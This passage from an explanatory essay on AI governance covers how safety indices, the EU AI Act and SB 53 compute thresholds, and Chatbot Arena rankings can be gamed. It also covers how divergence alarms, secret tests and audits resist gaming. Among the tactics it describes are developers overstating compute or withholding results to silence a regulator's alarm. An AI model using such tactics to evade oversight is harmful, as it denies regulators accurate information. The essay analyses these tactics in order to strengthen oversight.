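| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The best of ten versions scores lower when retested |
| Extremal | A relation that holds in the normal range fails outside it | Near full marks, scores depend mostly on faulty questions |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change what it stood for | A company answers a safety survey and changes nothing else |
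| Adversarial | People who know the rule act to satisfy it | A developer stops training just below a legal threshold |

Transparent companies may well be safer on average, but a company could raise its score on the AI Safety Index without making its models any safer, because one of the index's 37 indicators is whether the company returned the institute's own survey.

Anyone who wants to raise a score on a weighted index at the lowest cost will focus on the component that adds the most points per dollar. For example, a company that needs five more points on a regulator's three-component index would start with that component.

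| Component | Weight | Cost of one point on the component | Cost of five points on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 0.5 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring of AI used inside the company | 0.3 | $3 million | $50 million |
| Published policies | 0.2 | $0.1 million | **$2.5 million** |

The company will write policies, although they have the smallest weight. Doubling the weight on testing wouldn't change this, because policies would still be cheaper. If the regulator instead scored each company by its weakest component, better policies would help only a company whose policies were its weakest component.

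A company can silence a divergence alarm by shifting either side of the relation. In the earlier worked example, a model's unexplained gain was worth 3.3 times more compute, and the alarm's threshold was 2.5. The company could withhold its best benchmark results. It could also report about a third more compute, which would reduce the unexplained part to 2.5. It might be able to do this without lying, by counting failed runs or the training of a larger model that produced some of the data.

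Combining this alarm with a legal limit on compute would make both harder to cheat. A developer that overstates its compute to hide a divergence brings its reported figure closer to the limit, and one that understates its compute to stay below the limit widens the divergence. But a developer already far above the limit can overstate its compute freely, and a developer can also shrink the divergence by withholding capability results, which doesn't affect the compute figure.

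### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

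The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
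- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes is high once 10,000 registered EU businesses use it
- the number of registered end users

The list has no weights, so a developer can't work out the easiest way to stay below a threshold, but it also can't be sure whether it is below one.

These other criteria matter because the compute test misses efficient models. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was less than a third of the threshold. If Kimi K3 had been trained on the same amount of data as V3, it would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and about a tenth more data would have put it over the threshold.

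A fixed threshold also covers less of the danger each year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 8 × 10²³ in December 2026. At sixfold a year, it would take about 1.5 × 10²³. Meanwhile, growing training budgets push more models above the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold for this reason.

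California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bases developers' duties on two indicators, training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly accounts for the shift of compute away from pretraining. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

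A company must meet both the compute test and the revenue test, which makes this a two-of-two alarm rule, so high compute can't make up for low revenue. The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never meet the test, however capable its models became. The test also lags, since a company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

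SB 53's future is uncertain because an executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws, IMD reports. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still using SB 53 as a reference for its reviewers, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

### Optimising for a ranking

A ranking can distort behaviour even without legal force. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

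The site's statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and assumes nobody has selected the results. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. The researchers then submitted several private versions to the real site and confirmed that picking the best one gave an advantage, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

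Some of the gain can be legitimate, since a company that tests ten different models and releases the best has a better product. Gains between identical models are luck, and a fresh round of votes after release would remove them. Limiting companies to three private versions would still leave a gain of about 55 points if scores follow a bell curve. Publishing every score would let readers see how much selection had occurred.

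Distortions in one ranking can spread to others. The Future of Life Institute used the Arena's rankings, among other evidence, to decide which companies to grade.

### Making a trigger harder to game

The choice of tests can matter a lot, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest. Secret tests make it harder for developers to train models on the questions, but outsiders can't check them for errors. A test also stays secret only if the developer can't read the questions as they pass through its servers. Testers can replace the questions regularly, but this breaks the trend in scores. Keeping some old questions in each new version would let analysts link its scale to the previous one.

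Unpredictable weights have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers choose how to weigh the indicators within each domain and keeps their individual grades confidential, so companies can't calculate which indicator would raise their grade most for the effort. The institute admits that this makes the grading less consistent. It also urges companies to replace the qualitative thresholds in their safety frameworks with quantitative ones. The case for numbers is stronger there, even though they seem to invite gaming, because a company that writes a vague threshold for itself also decides what it means.

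Outside auditors can check the figures on both sides of a divergence, as METR did at Anthropic. Their independence depends on who pays them and who controls publication. Even an auditor the company doesn't pay isn't independent enough if the company can redact the main evidence. In its latest survey, the institute therefore asks companies about their evaluators' financial and governance ties.

Perhaps the most useful change would be for an alarm to trigger an inquiry instead of a penalty. In the example above, a company could gain five points for $2.5 million. It would spend that to avoid a $50 million delay, but if falling short led only to a $1 million inquiry, reporting its honest score would be cheaper. The EU's presumption partly works this way, because a developer can contest it, but the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the developer's arguments.

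An inquiry also suits a divergence alarm, which shows that something needs explaining but doesn't identify what it is. The regulator would need a deadline and the power to demand compute records and unreleased test results. METR's review of Anthropic took longer than the gap between some of the company's major releases, so a regulator may have to require temporary precautions before it has an explanation.
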